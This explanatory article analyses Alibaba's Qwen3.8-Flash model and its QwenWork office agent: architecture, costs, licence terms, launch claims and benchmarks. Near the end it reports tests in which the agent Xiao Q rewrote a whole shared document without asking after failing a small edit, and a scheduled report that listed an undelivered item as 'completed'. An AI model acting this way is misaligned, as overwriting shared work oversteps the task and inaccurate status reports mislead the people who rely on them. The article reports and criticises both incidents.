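The indexer's block keys add about 0.15 GB at 200,000 tokens. The DeltaNet memories add less than 0.06 GB at any length if they also use two bytes per number.

A small cache is especially useful for agents because they spend much of their time waiting. While a script runs or an image loads, the provider must either keep the session's cache in memory or discard it and reprocess the whole history later. With a cache a quarter of the size, the same memory can hold four times as many waiting sessions. That makes it cheaper for Alibaba to offer a steep discount on repeated input.

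To reuse DeltaNet's memory, the server has to save a copy of it at any point where a later call might resume. This is because the server can cut a list of keys back to an earlier point, but it cannot remove the latest tokens from a blended summary. LMSYS wrote memory management for this combination that works with SGLang's existing system for reusing shared text.

The model also keeps its reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default. Unsloth reproduces Qwen's explanation that this makes decisions more consistent, avoids repeated reasoning and uses the cache better. Deleting old reasoning would break the cache match, as any other trimming does, but keeping it makes the history grow faster.

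### Lookup tables and the Gated Residual

Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters in its main model and another 51 billion in tables that hold information about short sequences of tokens. For each token, the model looks up the two-token and three-token sequences that end there and adds the stored information near the start of the network. SemiAnalysis points out that the tables bring the total to 176 billion parameters, and that a small layer for drafting output adds 4 billion. A server sized for the headline figure of 125 billion will not have enough space.

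The tables need very little computation. The server can identify the entries it needs as soon as it has the tokens, so it can keep the tables in ordinary computer memory and fetch the entries while the chip works on the first layer. When LMSYS tried this on four Nvidia H200 chips, moving the tables freed about 23 GiB on each chip and raised the cache capacity from 1.84 million tokens to 3.28 million, with no measurable loss of speed. At 200,000 tokens per session, that is enough for 16 sessions instead of 9.

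The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) connects this part of the design with export controls, which have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips. The connection is plausible because the tables move parameters out of the scarcest kind of memory, but the tables would save money on any chip.

In a small test model, adding the tables raised the average score from 45.44 to 47.94. When Qiu and colleagues removed experts to keep the total number of parameters constant, the tables did not clearly improve the score. A parameter in a table therefore doesn't seem to help more than one in an expert, so the tables' advantage is that they are cheap to store. As the tables grew, scores on the Chinese benchmarks kept rising after most of the others had levelled off, which should suit a product aimed mainly at Chinese offices.

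The Gated Residual helps training more than serving. In most models, each layer reads from and adds to a single running record called the residual stream. Flash-Next has four of these streams in parallel. Gates control how much the next layer reads from each number in each stream, and one more number per stream controls how much the layer writes back. In the smaller test models, this design raised the average score from 50.91 to 54.66.

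But four streams mean more data to move for every token. The team halved this data movement by storing the streams at lower precision. It also tried letting each layer read only the two most important streams. This had almost no effect in pretraining but clearly reduced quality after post-training, so the team dropped the idea.

### From faster attention to faster tasks

Qiu and colleagues timed sparse attention against a standard implementation of full attention. At 1 million tokens, sparse attention was 7.6 times faster in prefill, when the model processes its input, and 4.9 times faster in decode, when it generates output. The timings are for kernels, the routines that carry out individual operations on a chip. They cover only the index search and attention in the 12 sparse layers. The experts and the 36 DeltaNet layers take as long as before.

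If attention takes up a fraction *f* of the model's running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole model becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times faster. A 7.6-fold speedup in attention makes the model about 1.8 times faster if attention takes up half the running time, but only 21% faster if it takes up one fifth. An agent also waits for downloads, scripts and other tools. If the model accounted for 60% of a job's duration, the 1.8-fold speedup would make the whole job about 1.35 times faster.

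LMSYS measured this effect on other parts of the model. Its engineers made one routine for the Gated Residual 2.05 times faster and another 1.96 times faster. In separate tests, the whole model's throughput rose by 7.6% and 5.5%. SemiAnalysis adds that sparse attention often loses some of its theoretical advantage because the chip has to build the index and collect data scattered across its memory.

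The speedup from sparse attention also begins only at about 64,000 tokens. The hypothetical 30-step job would stay below that length for its first 22 steps and finish at 80,000, so sparse attention would hardly make it faster. On office jobs of that size, most of the saving must come from the small number of active parameters and the smaller cache. Sparse attention matters more when someone gives the agent a whole archive or keeps one conversation going for days.

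*GateSight* (2026), a paper on trimming caches, tested Flash-Next on H200 chips with 260,000 tokens of history per session. The system could fit nine sessions at once and produced 74 tokens a second in total, compared with four sessions and 34 tokens a second for a model with 27 billion parameters. Flash-Next had a little over twice the throughput, but each user received only about eight tokens a second with either model. Reducing the cache to a tenth of its size raised Flash-Next's throughput to 388 tokens a second, so memory was clearly the main limit, even with this design.

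On newer hardware with a lighter load, LMSYS reached 540 tokens a second for a single user, using four Nvidia B200 chips and a compressed version of the weights. That speed relies on drafting, in which the small extra layer predicts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Each pass produced 3.3 tokens on average. To save time, the drafting layer reuses the sparse selection it already has. Qiu and colleagues found that drafts were just as accurate with sparse attention as with full attention.

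Neither test used Alibaba's own servers. The company has given one figure for the hosted model, which IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reported on 22 September. Alibaba had Qwen3.8 adapt SGLang to run Qwen3.8-Flash on a new chip from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor unit, and the changes raised the throughput of a single copy of the model by 96%. It's hard to know how much of that gain reflects a slow starting point, since software for a new chip usually has a lot of room for improvement.

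Users can also reduce the model's reasoning, but this doesn't always save time. According to the model card that Unsloth reproduces, an agent that reasons less may analyse a problem poorly, fail and retry, and so take longer and use more tokens.

### Training cost

Flash-Next's predecessor, Qwen3.7-Plus, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Flash-Next has about a third as many active parameters and was trained on about a third as many tokens. Because computation grows in proportion to both, pretraining took roughly a ninth as many arithmetic operations.

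Qiu and colleagues compared the two models on 14 benchmarks before post-training. Flash-Next led on eight and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) mentions only tests of general knowledge, mathematical reasoning and coding that Flash-Next won. Flash-Next scored lower on MATH, a harder mathematics test (72.78 against 74.38), and on MultiPL-E (79.09 against 81.68). Overall, the models are about equal, which is impressive because Flash-Next uses a ninth of the computation.

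凤凰网 also reports Alibaba's claim that training costs fell by almost 90%. That matches the one-ninth figure in the technical report, so it is probably the same estimate. Arithmetic operations are only part of the cost, since Alibaba also had to pay for post-training and for the experiments that led to the design.

Stable training also helped, because sudden jumps in error can force a team to go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat the work. In a test with the learning rate at four times its best value, the old recipe had 183 such jumps per 10,000 steps, while the new recipe had none. The improvement came partly from the Gated Residual and partly from Muon, a newer method for updating parameters. The real training run also finished without any such jumps.

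The lower cost of running the model matters more to QwenWork's users than the lower training cost, because Alibaba pays for training once but pays to run the model every time an agent takes a step. Cheaper training makes it easier to replace the model often.

### The licence

Anyone can download Flash-Next, but Qwen's licence requires a company to get separate permission before any commercial use if it or an affiliate sells access to language models or runs an "AI Work Assistant" business. The licence defines such an assistant as an independent product mainly for coding or office work, and gives Qoder and QwenWork as examples. A company can still use the model internally without this permission, as long as outsiders get no access to the model or its output.

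A maker of accounting software could build Flash-Next into its product without asking Alibaba, because the permission requirement does not cover an assistant inside a product with another main purpose. Tencent would have to ask first because it makes a competing product, WorkBuddy. Any product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the model's name.

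Alibaba licenses Flash-Next, the model that would be most useful to a competitor building a cheap office agent, more strictly than its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that companies selling model access or coding assistants based on Qwen3.8-Max need a separate licence only if their revenue is above $50 million a year. The Flash-Next licence has no such threshold. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, comes under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

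The terms may also matter in Europe. The Next Web notes that the EU's AI Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from two documentation duties, but that models offered for payment should not get the exemption. Flash-Next would probably have trouble qualifying, since some companies need Alibaba's permission to use it commercially.

Alibaba has since released other Qwen4 models on different terms. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 November that the new flagship has 2.4 trillion parameters and that Alibaba is keeping its weights private. In early December, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model with the latest Qwen architecture (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

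## The launch of Standard mode on 26 August 2026

On the evening of 26 August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash and made it available immediately in QwenWork through the new Standard mode. Alibaba also said that two modes, Standard and Advanced, would replace the four tiers QwenWork had in its first weeks.

News outlets described the two-mode plan differently. 紫牛新闻 and 钛媒体's *千问办公首发上线Qwen3.8-Flash，生成速度提升100%，Token消耗减少75%* both report that QwenWork would have only two modes. 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问办公上线Qwen3.8-Flash及标准模式* (2026) leaves out "only", and 陈 writes that QwenWork would mainly offer these two. 陈's wording proved the most accurate, because the menu still listed Qwen3.8-Max separately in mid-September and Alibaba opened a list of ten models to users in November.

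### Who got Standard mode and what Advanced mode runs

Alibaba said that "all users" could use Standard mode but did not specify which types of account. QwenWork had been open to individuals and companies since 3 August, so the phrase presumably covered free users, subscribers and enterprise customers. Alibaba promised only that tasks would use fewer credits, so free users would still draw on their sign-up credits and subscribers on their monthly allowance.

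The phrase is least certain for enterprises, because an employer may limit what its staff can use. When Alibaba opened the longer list of models in November, it specified that the choice was for users of the personal and enterprise standard editions, according to 第一财经's *千问办公上线Qwen4-Max、MiniMax等10款模型* (2026). 智东西's *终于！千问办公敞开大门，Kimi、GLM、DeepSeek都来了* (2026) reports that administrators could also decide which departments, user groups or individuals had access to each model. Alibaba mentioned no such limits in August.

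Alibaba also did not name the model behind Advanced mode. It was probably not Qwen3.8-Max, which had its own entry in the menu. 杨 (2026), in *千问办公上线Qwen4、MiniMax等10款模型*, describes Standard, Advanced and Qwen3.8-Max as the three choices before the November update.

The name "Advanced" does little to identify the model behind it. It was already one of QwenWork's four original tiers, below Flagship. QoderWork also had an Advanced tier, below one called Premium, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model selection*. In the same guide, Alibaba Cloud says it adds strong models from across the industry and replaces old ones as performance and the market change. Because the tier doesn't name its model, Alibaba can do this without changing the menu, so anyone who tests Advanced mode in September and again in October may be using two different models.

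### What the office version changes

The version of Qwen3.8-Flash that Alibaba sells through its API has to work in software Alibaba does not control. Developers can use it in tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash*. The office version has to work in only one harness, so Alibaba's model and product teams could adjust the model and the harness to each other. According to 陈, the extra training in planning, tool choice and context compression was meant to reduce detours.

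Alibaba has not published before-and-after results for any of these skills, but the hypothetical job described earlier gives an idea of what each could save. That job starts with 20,000 tokens of files, adds 2,000 at each of 30 steps, and uses 1.47 million input tokens in total.

With a better plan, an agent needs fewer steps. An agent that plans badly may start on the slides before it has read all the reports, and then have to rebuild the slides. Since the agent rereads its history at every step, cutting the steps by a third reduces the total input by almost half.

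Choosing the wrong tool uses tokens beyond the call itself, because the useless result stays in the history. In the example, each wasted step adds 80,000 input tokens wherever it comes in the job, because the agent reads a shorter history when the mistake is early but then rereads the result more often. Large results add far more. Suppose that at step 5 the agent needs a single figure and opens a 40,000-token file, when a search would have returned 2,000 tokens. It then rereads the extra 38,000 tokens in each of 25 more calls.

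Compression replaces part of the history with a summary, and it is hard to know what to keep. A good summary keeps the file names, the figures and the remaining work, and drops the dead ends. If the summary omits an invoice number, the agent has to reopen the file or, worse, may guess the number.

Alibaba also says that inference optimisation and a custom harness raised throughput, but it has not described either. Inference optimisation changes how the servers run the model, for instance by drafting several tokens at once. This makes each call faster without reducing the number of tokens. A harness can reduce both tokens and steps by shortening tool descriptions, trimming long results before adding them to the context, and letting the model request several actions together. For example, an agent that opens nine brokers' reports in one step avoids eight calls.

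| Change to the 30-step job | Input tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 million | |
| Planning: 20 steps instead of 30 | 0.78 million | −47% |
| Tool choice: a 40,000-token result at step 5 | 2.42 million | +65% |
| Compression: history cut from 50,000 tokens to 15,000 after step 15 | 1.00 million | −32% |
| Harness: nine files opened in one step | 1.24 million | −16% |

The compression figure includes the extra call that writes the summary. To cut the input by 75% through planning alone, the agent would have to finish the job in about 12 steps. Several smaller improvements could together have the same effect, especially if the agent previously wasted many steps.

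### 95% of daily tasks

At the launch, Alibaba said that Standard mode can complete 95% of daily tasks, generates about 100% faster per task and uses 75% fewer tokens on average. The speed and token figures come from what Alibaba calls tests in real office scenarios. Alibaba did not publish the tasks, the number of runs, the comparison setting or the definition of a successful result. The headline of 钛媒体's news brief omits the qualifiers "about" and "on average".

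The 95% could be a success rate, meaning that Standard mode completed 95 of every 100 tasks Alibaba tried. Or Alibaba may have sorted its users' tasks and classed 5% as complex. The wording fits a classification slightly better, because Alibaba describes the other 5% as complex tasks that need Advanced mode, not as failures. In that case, the figure doesn't measure how often Standard mode succeeds. For example, if Standard mode completed 90% of the suitable tasks on the first try, a user who ran everything in it could count on a good result about 86% of the time.

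Alibaba's in-house test of office work, CoWorkBench, has long tasks in finance, law, medicine and other fields. Flash-Next scored 73.9 on it, according to the model card that Unsloth reproduces. This score is compatible with the 95% figure, since the office version has had extra training and the CoWorkBench tasks are probably harder than a normal day's work. However, CoWorkBench scores have been published for several models, while no published test supports the 95% figure.

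Even if the 5% figure is accurate, it is not negligible for a regular user. MuleRun's paying customers averaged 13 tasks a week, so they would need Advanced mode about once every week and a half. Complex tasks also tend to be long. If each used ten times as many tokens as an ordinary task, they would account for about a third of all tokens.

### About 100% faster

A 100% increase means twice the speed, but Alibaba's phrase "single-task generation speed" is ambiguous. It could mean the number of tokens the model writes per second, or how quickly it generates everything a task needs. In the second case, generation time halves, and that reduction already includes the effect of the token saving.

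If the doubled speed refers to tokens per second, the time saved depends on which tokens the agent saves. If the entire 75% saving applies to generated tokens, the model writes a quarter as many tokens at twice the speed, so generation takes an eighth of the time. Time spent on tools stays the same.

In early August, QwenWork took 41 minutes to write a weekly industry report, according to 钛媒体's *耗时41分钟，千问办公押注了怎样的Agent未来？*. The table is based on the assumption that generation accounted for 60% of that time.

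| Case | Generation | Tools and waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 24.6 min | 16.4 min | 41.0 min |
| Twice the speed, same output | 12.3 min | 16.4 min | 28.7 min |
| Twice the speed, a quarter of the output | 3.1 min | 16.4 min | 19.5 min |

So even on the most favourable reading, this job would be only about twice as fast overall. Jobs that depend more on tools would gain less. One example is the online shop in the July trial, because a faster language model does not speed up the creation of product pictures.

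The eightfold reduction is also unlikely if Alibaba counted every token. Output made up only about 1% of the tokens in the Token Plan example, so almost all of a 75% saving would have to come from input. Output could still fall if the agent took fewer steps. In the 12-step version of the hypothetical job, the model writes 60% less, and doubling its speed would cut generation time to a fifth of the original. The agent would also use fewer tools, which would save more time than the table shows.

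### 75% fewer tokens

QwenWork users have a budget of credits rather than tokens, so an agent that uses a quarter of the tokens won't necessarily complete four times as many tasks. Credit use may not fall by the same proportion. Compression in the example spares the agent from rereading 525,000 tokens, or 36% of the input. Almost all of those tokens are cached, so at the Qwen3.6-Plus rates given earlier, this saves only about 10.5 of the job's 62 credits, before subtracting the credits used to write the summary. A cheaper model can also use fewer credits per token. Alibaba says that Standard mode uses fewer credits, but the launch announcement doesn't give a percentage.

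The comparison also depends on which setting Alibaba used as the baseline. Qwen3.8-Max would be an easy one to beat because it generates more tokens than its rivals. If Alibaba used it, someone who had run every job on Qwen3.8-Max could save a great deal, but someone who had used the old Economy tier might save nothing, especially since subscribers could use that tier free for a limited time.

An average saving per task can also hide a small saving on the large tasks that matter most to a subscription. Suppose three small tasks use 100,000 tokens each and one large task uses 1 million. If Standard mode saves 95% on each small task and 15% on the large one, the average saving per task is 75%. But total use falls from 1.3 million tokens to 865,000, a saving of only 33%.

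A model that gives up early uses few tokens, so the useful measure is tokens per completed task, which also depends on the success rate. If the old setting succeeded on 95% of tasks and Standard mode on 75%, Standard mode would use about 32% as many tokens per completed task as the old setting (0.25 × 95/75). The same budget would cover about three times as many completed tasks, rather than four. That is still a large saving, but the user would have to notice the failures and rerun those tasks.

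### When less reasoning costs more

The model can use fewer tokens by reasoning less before it acts. According to the model card that Unsloth reproduces, Flash-Next reasons by default and has three effort settings (low, medium and xhigh). The card's warning about failures and retries applies to the lower settings, which can speed up each reply but slow down the whole task.

The hypothetical job, which uses about 62 credits at the Qwen3.6-Plus rates, shows how quickly this can happen. Halving the output from 500 tokens a step to 250 would save 9 credits. But if the weaker reasoning leads to four extra steps, rereading the longer history cancels that saving. The job uses about 62 credits again, and total token use rises by 22%.

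For agent tasks, Qwen also recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and another 131,072 for the final response. Most steps would need far fewer, but the high limits give the model room to work through a hard problem.

Alibaba has not said which effort setting Standard mode uses. Extra training in planning may let the office version reason briefly without making more mistakes. The 75% figure also depends on how Alibaba counted tokens. It includes the tokens used on mistakes if Alibaba counted every retry until the task was finished, but it leaves out the most wasteful runs if Alibaba counted only successful ones.

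### Standard mode as the default

钛媒体 found that in mid-September Standard mode was preselected, marked as recommended and listed at the top of the menu, above Advanced mode and Qwen3.8-Max. Within two months of the July test version, Alibaba had changed the default from a preview of its largest model to a much cheaper model.

This is probably an improvement for most users, because they no longer have to find the right tier by trial and error. For example, someone who only wants tidier meeting notes can ignore the menu.

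Users may ignore the mode setting even when they have a difficult job. Many people keep a preselected option, and the label gives them another reason to. They may then take a poor result as the limit of what QwenWork can do, when Advanced mode might have handled the task. The default also makes usage figures hard to interpret. If 95% of tasks ran in Standard mode, that could mean the mode was good enough or that few people changed the setting.

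It isn't always easy to tell which tasks are complex, so a user who wants a report could reasonably choose either mode. 陈 lists organising long documents, extracting the main points of a meeting, writing reports and editing text as work for Standard mode. But in its guide to QoderWork, Alibaba Cloud recommended the top tier for multi-step tasks and research reports. Qoder's documentation also put long-form writing and competitive analysis in the Premium tier. Better models may have made some of these jobs routine, and a short progress report is much easier than a market study.

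Users can start in Standard mode and switch if the work goes badly. According to Qoder, QoderWork users could change models in the middle of a session, and the new choice applied to all later messages. If QwenWork works the same way, users can keep their files and conversation when they switch.

Switching models during a job adds to the cost, however, because the server's cache holds calculations made by one model, and a model with different parameters cannot reuse them. If the user switched after step 15 of the hypothetical job, the new model would have to process all 50,000 tokens of history as fresh input, which costs ten times as much as cached input at the Qwen3.6-Plus rates. It is therefore cheaper to switch early, or to start in Advanced mode if the job is clearly difficult.

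### The international edition

Alibaba opened the international edition of QwenWork on the same day, a few hours before Standard mode. Individuals and companies outside China could use it on the web or through a desktop program and sign up with a Google account or an email address, 香港商報 reports. It also accepted Alibaba Cloud international accounts. The edition connected to Slack and Notion, two workplace apps common outside China, and Alibaba planned to add connections to companies' databases and workflows.

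Alibaba is aiming the edition at fast-growing markets in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, according to FutureCIO's *Alibaba unveils QwenWork International Edition* (2026). The interface was available only in English and Simplified Chinese at launch, with Traditional Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and other languages to follow. MuleRun already had business users in Mexico, Brazil and Japan, whose main languages are among those planned.

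The desktop program has a feature called Awareness, which stores a user's preferences, working style and earlier context between sessions so that they don't have to repeat instructions. Users can turn it off at any time.

It is unclear whether overseas users had Standard mode at launch. 香港商報 published its report before the evening announcement, so it could hardly have mentioned the new mode. FutureCIO described the international edition two days later without mentioning Standard mode or Qwen3.8-Flash. Alibaba's "all users" might include people overseas, but the launch coverage in China describes only the domestic service.

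## How users reach coding, office work and long-running automation

A QwenWork user asks for a web page, a spreadsheet or a daily report in the same way, by describing the result in a conversation on the website, in the desktop program or in a chat app. Feishu users can message a QwenWork bot directly or mention it in a group, and the result comes back to the same chat, as 象先志 reports. Users can also reach QwenWork through DingTalk and WeCom, Tencent's workplace messaging app. The desktop program can open files on the user's disk, while the web version needs an upload or a connector.

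Standard mode probably offers the same functions as Advanced mode. The launch text carried by Zhitong Finance (2026) separates the modes by task difficulty, and TechNode does not list separate functions for each. The harness provides the tools, so changing the model should not remove any. Flash-Next also accepts images, which an agent needs for checking a slide or operating a program from its screen.

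The tester in DoNews' *千问办公2.0实测* could not use team collaboration with a personal account and needed a company account.

Alibaba's published test scores, from the model card that Unsloth reproduces, are for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, not the office version that runs in Standard mode. The office version had extra training that may make it better at office tasks, and it runs in a different harness from the ones Qwen names for its coding tests.

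### Web pages and shared applications

A user who needs a conference sign-up page can describe the form, the programme and the look of the page, and the agent writes the code and publishes it. Alibaba includes a domain for the page and a database for what visitors enter. The user doesn't need to code or set up a server, according to FutureCIO.

The database makes the page an application by storing the answers people enter in the form. The organiser gets all 200 answers in a single list, and the page can close registration when the room is full.

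In early September, Alibaba added a "multi-user workbench" (多人工作台). Securities Times' *千问办公推出“多人工作台”* (2026) lists the workbench's uses as event organisation, coordination between schools and parents, and teamwork in companies. Alibaba wants to save such groups from paying for subscription software or waiting for custom development.

Shared applications are harder to get right. If two parents book the last place on a school trip at the same moment, the application has to accept one and refuse the other. It also has to stop parents from reading notes about other people's children. The person who requested the application may miss both problems when trying it alone, so a group should test it with several accounts before relying on it.

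Qwen tested Flash-Next on several kinds of programming. In the SWE-bench tests, the agent is given an existing software project and a description of a bug or missing feature. It edits the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. The comparison models include DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic. A dash means Qwen gives no score.

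| Test | Task | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Change existing software | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Carry out programming tasks as an agent | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Change software in various programming languages | 81.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 | – | 77.5 |
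| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole project from a description | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| Vision2Web | Build websites from visual material | 64.0 | 62.9 | 42.1 | – | – |
| RecreationBench | Recreate an application | 49.9 | 47.1 | 30.2 | – | – |

Flash-Next is less than a point ahead of Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro, but it uses 6 billion parameters per token, while the smaller model uses all 27 billion. That is a good result for a model meant to be cheap to run. Flash-Next's lead grows to 16.5 points on DeepSWE.

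Qwen ran DeepSWE in two harnesses, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, and reported each model's higher score, which for Flash-Next came from mini-SWE-agent. A developer who uses only one of them may not get the reported score, and QwenWork users are on a third harness.

NL2Repo-Bench is closer to what most QwenWork users want, because they start with a description and no code. Flash-Next scores 6.1 points below DeepSeek-V4-Flash on this benchmark. Qwen blocked commands that would have downloaded the project the model was supposed to write, so that the model couldn't copy it.

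Vision2Web and RecreationBench are also relevant to people who ask for web pages and applications. GPT-5.4 graded the Vision2Web results, so that score partly reflects another model's judgement. RecreationBench is Alibaba's own test and covers applications for Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, Android and the web.

### Documents and company knowledge

Coding ability also matters to people who never look at code. When QwenWork made the Alphabet slide deck in July, it wrote and ran a script that built the slides. Making a spreadsheet with formulas or a chart with the right scale can also involve writing and running code.

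Preparing a company document also requires background knowledge. 象先志 gives the example of a price quotation. The agent can easily make the table, but the company may be unable to send it if a salesperson has promised the customer something else, the price has expired, or a discount needs a particular manager's approval. An experienced employee knows whom to ask about these issues.

On 22 September, Alibaba launched a function called enterprise context (企业上下文) to supply this background. It compresses and organises the data a company has built up, and updates the result as the business changes. The agent looks up the part it needs, much as it would open a skill, instead of reading the whole archive. Alibaba says a dedicated model does the processing at very low token cost.

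This could save a lot of rereading. In the 30-step job described earlier, the starting files accounted for 600,000 of the 1.47 million input tokens. If the agent could find the relevant facts in 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000, it would read 450,000 fewer tokens over the whole job. Caching would reduce the saving in credits, and the agent would still have to find the right facts.

Much of what employees know isn't in any file. Alibaba's QwenNote A2, a recording card that costs 1,199 yuan according to DoNews, is meant to capture some of it. The card uploads encrypted audio, which the service transcribes and then deletes, keeping only the text and the minutes. 象先志 thinks people may speak more freely if no recording survives, but notes that nobody can then check a disputed sentence against the audio. The agent may also mistake a passing remark such as "We could try that" for a decision, even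 when a later speaker rejected the idea.

On 12 August, Alibaba added a company skill library, where one employee can turn a method into a skill for everyone to use. Sharing a skill also spreads any mistakes in it. For example, if a law firm's due-diligence skill contains an outdated legal rule, every new report may repeat it, so somebody has to maintain the skill after its author changes jobs.

QwenWork's connectors also work with software other than DingTalk. Companies on the flagship enterprise edition can copy their staff directory from Feishu into QwenWork, and Alibaba announced in September that it would connect QwenWork to Salesforce on Alibaba Cloud. At the launch, Chen Yusen, who runs QwenWork, mentioned a partner who used it from Feishu and said this was not a problem. Supporting other software gives companies less reason to use DingTalk, but it lets Alibaba sell QwenWork to companies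 that don't intend to change their chat software.

Version 2.0, released on 9 November, added collaboration spaces where several people share files and a discussion with the agent. DoNews tried one with old planning records for a tea and coffee seminar. The agent, Xiao Q (小Q), sorted the spreadsheets into duties and open questions. When a colleague suggested that one person receive all the sponsored drinks, Xiao Q listed the idea as something to confirm and did not assign anyone.

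The testers had to put their material into DingTalk before using the space, and Xiao Q answered only when they mentioned it by name. That is a small adjustment for a team already on DingTalk, but a team that works in WeChat would have to move its files and keep both places up to date.

In the same version, users can watch the agent, Xiao Q, edit an online document beside the conversation. When DoNews asked it to turn one paragraph about staff duties into a list, it tried to replace the text block by block, but a stray dash broke the formatting, and then several lines merged into one. After more attempts, it rewrote the whole document, explaining that the document was short and its content settled. The list then came out correctly.

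Rewriting a longer document in full could erase changes that colleagues are making at the same time. Early users of Wukong complained about this kind of damage. An agent that can't complete a small edit should ask before replacing the whole document.

Two companies described much larger jobs at the September launch. The food producer Yihai Kerry Arawana prepares proposals for its restaurant customers, combining recipes, ingredient prices and transport costs. This work used to involve more than 300 steps and take several people several days, and QwenWork reportedly reduced it to hours. At the law firm Fangda, some due-diligence jobs covered hundreds of companies and took more than ten lawyers several weeks. Agents now collect and check the information and prepare the working papers, and lawyers review the reports.

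These customers were chosen for a product launch, so they probably show QwenWork at its best. 象先志 adds that the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work has to be counted as working time. If an agent writes a report in five minutes and a lawyer needs four hours to check it, the saving is the original working time minus those four hours.

Qwen gives scores for two tests of this kind of work: Alibaba's own CoWorkBench, and JobBench, which asks models to do professional job tasks.

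| Model | CoWorkBench | JobBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Next | 73.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.7 | 33.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 65.1 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.1 | 41.3 |

Flash-Next ranks first on both JobBench and Alibaba's own CoWorkBench, but the order of the other models changes. The older Qwen3.7-Plus beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 20 points on CoWorkBench and loses to it by almost 14 on JobBench. CoWorkBench may unintentionally favor habits that Alibaba's models learned in training, or the two tests may simply measure different skills. In either case, JobBench is better evidence for Flash-Next, because Alibaba didn't write the test and Flash-Next's lead on it is large.

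### Scheduled work and control of the computer

A schedule lets the agent start without a new request. According to QoderWork's documentation, the program opens a new conversation at the set time, runs the saved instructions and stores the result for the user to read later. Qoder says the agent has the same connectors, skills and access to local files as in an ordinary conversation.

An instruction in a chat does not create a schedule. DoNews' testers asked Xiao Q to report any further changes to the seminar, and it replied that it understood. When a colleague later posted a change in the linked DingTalk group, Xiao Q didn't report it until the testers asked again. In the agent loop, a model runs only when it is called, so it can't monitor a group by itself. Other software has to call it, either at a fixed time or when a message arrives.

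The testers then set up a proper scheduled task that checked for progress every ten minutes. Xiao Q now notified them when a microphone failed and when a speaker's slides had a problem. If there was no news, it said so and repeated the unresolved points. One report listed a change to a delivery time under "completed" although the drinks had not arrived, which could easily have misled a manager who read only that heading.

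Frequent checks use credits even when they find nothing new. A task that runs every ten minutes runs 144 times a day. If each run used about 3.2 credits, as the Qwen3.6-Plus request in the earlier example did, the checks would use about 460 credits a day and exhaust the 2,000 sign-up credits in under five days. Running the task only during an eight-hour working day would cut daily use to about 150 credits. Qoder recommends running a complex task by hand first to see how many credits it uses.

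QoderWork's local program starts its scheduled tasks, so they can't start while the computer is off. This affects a midnight job more than a nine o'clock morning summary. QwenWork also has cloud agents, which don't depend on one person's laptop. Alibaba calls them always-on agents and suggests them for projects that span time zones. In IT168's example, an agent organises project files and writes English documents while part of an international team is asleep.

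The agent has to use the screen for programs that have no connector. Qoder describes an agent that can click, type and scroll in any desktop application, and fill in forms and extract data in a browser. Screen control normally uses a version of the agent loop in which the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs a click or text to type, and the harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Even a simple form can take dozens of steps.

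Qwen's scores suggest that it is currently much more dependable at calling tools than at using a computer or completing especially hard agent tasks. Toolathlon Verified tests tool use in realistic tasks, with one attempt at each, while OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use and Agents' Last Exam covers the hard agent tasks.

| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
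| Toolathlon Verified | 73.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 70.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks fully completed | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.8 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 52.3 | 48.0 | 21.5 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, tasks passed | 24.3 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam, score | 51.2 | 42.9 | 33.6 | – |

The two OSWorld rows come from the same runs. Flash-Next earned full marks on 19.4% of the tasks, and the partial score also counts marks from tasks it didn't complete. If the partial score is an average over all tasks, the completed tasks contributed 19.4 points and the other 80.6% contributed 32.9, which means Flash-Next earned about 41% of the available marks on the tasks it didn't complete.

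Long tasks produce this gap. Suppose a job has ten stages, the agent has an 85% chance of getting through each one, and any failure ends the job. The agent would finish about 20% of its jobs but earn about 46% of the marks. To finish half of its jobs, it would need a 93% chance at every stage.

Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-27B both completed 19.4% of the tasks, but Flash-Next has the higher partial score, so it got further before failing. The user might not notice the difference. If an agent fills in eight pages of a ten-page customs form, the form is still unfinished, and somebody has to check which pages are right. Partial progress is more useful when the work divides into separate pieces. For example, if an agent downloads eight of ten sales reports, a colleague can download the other two.

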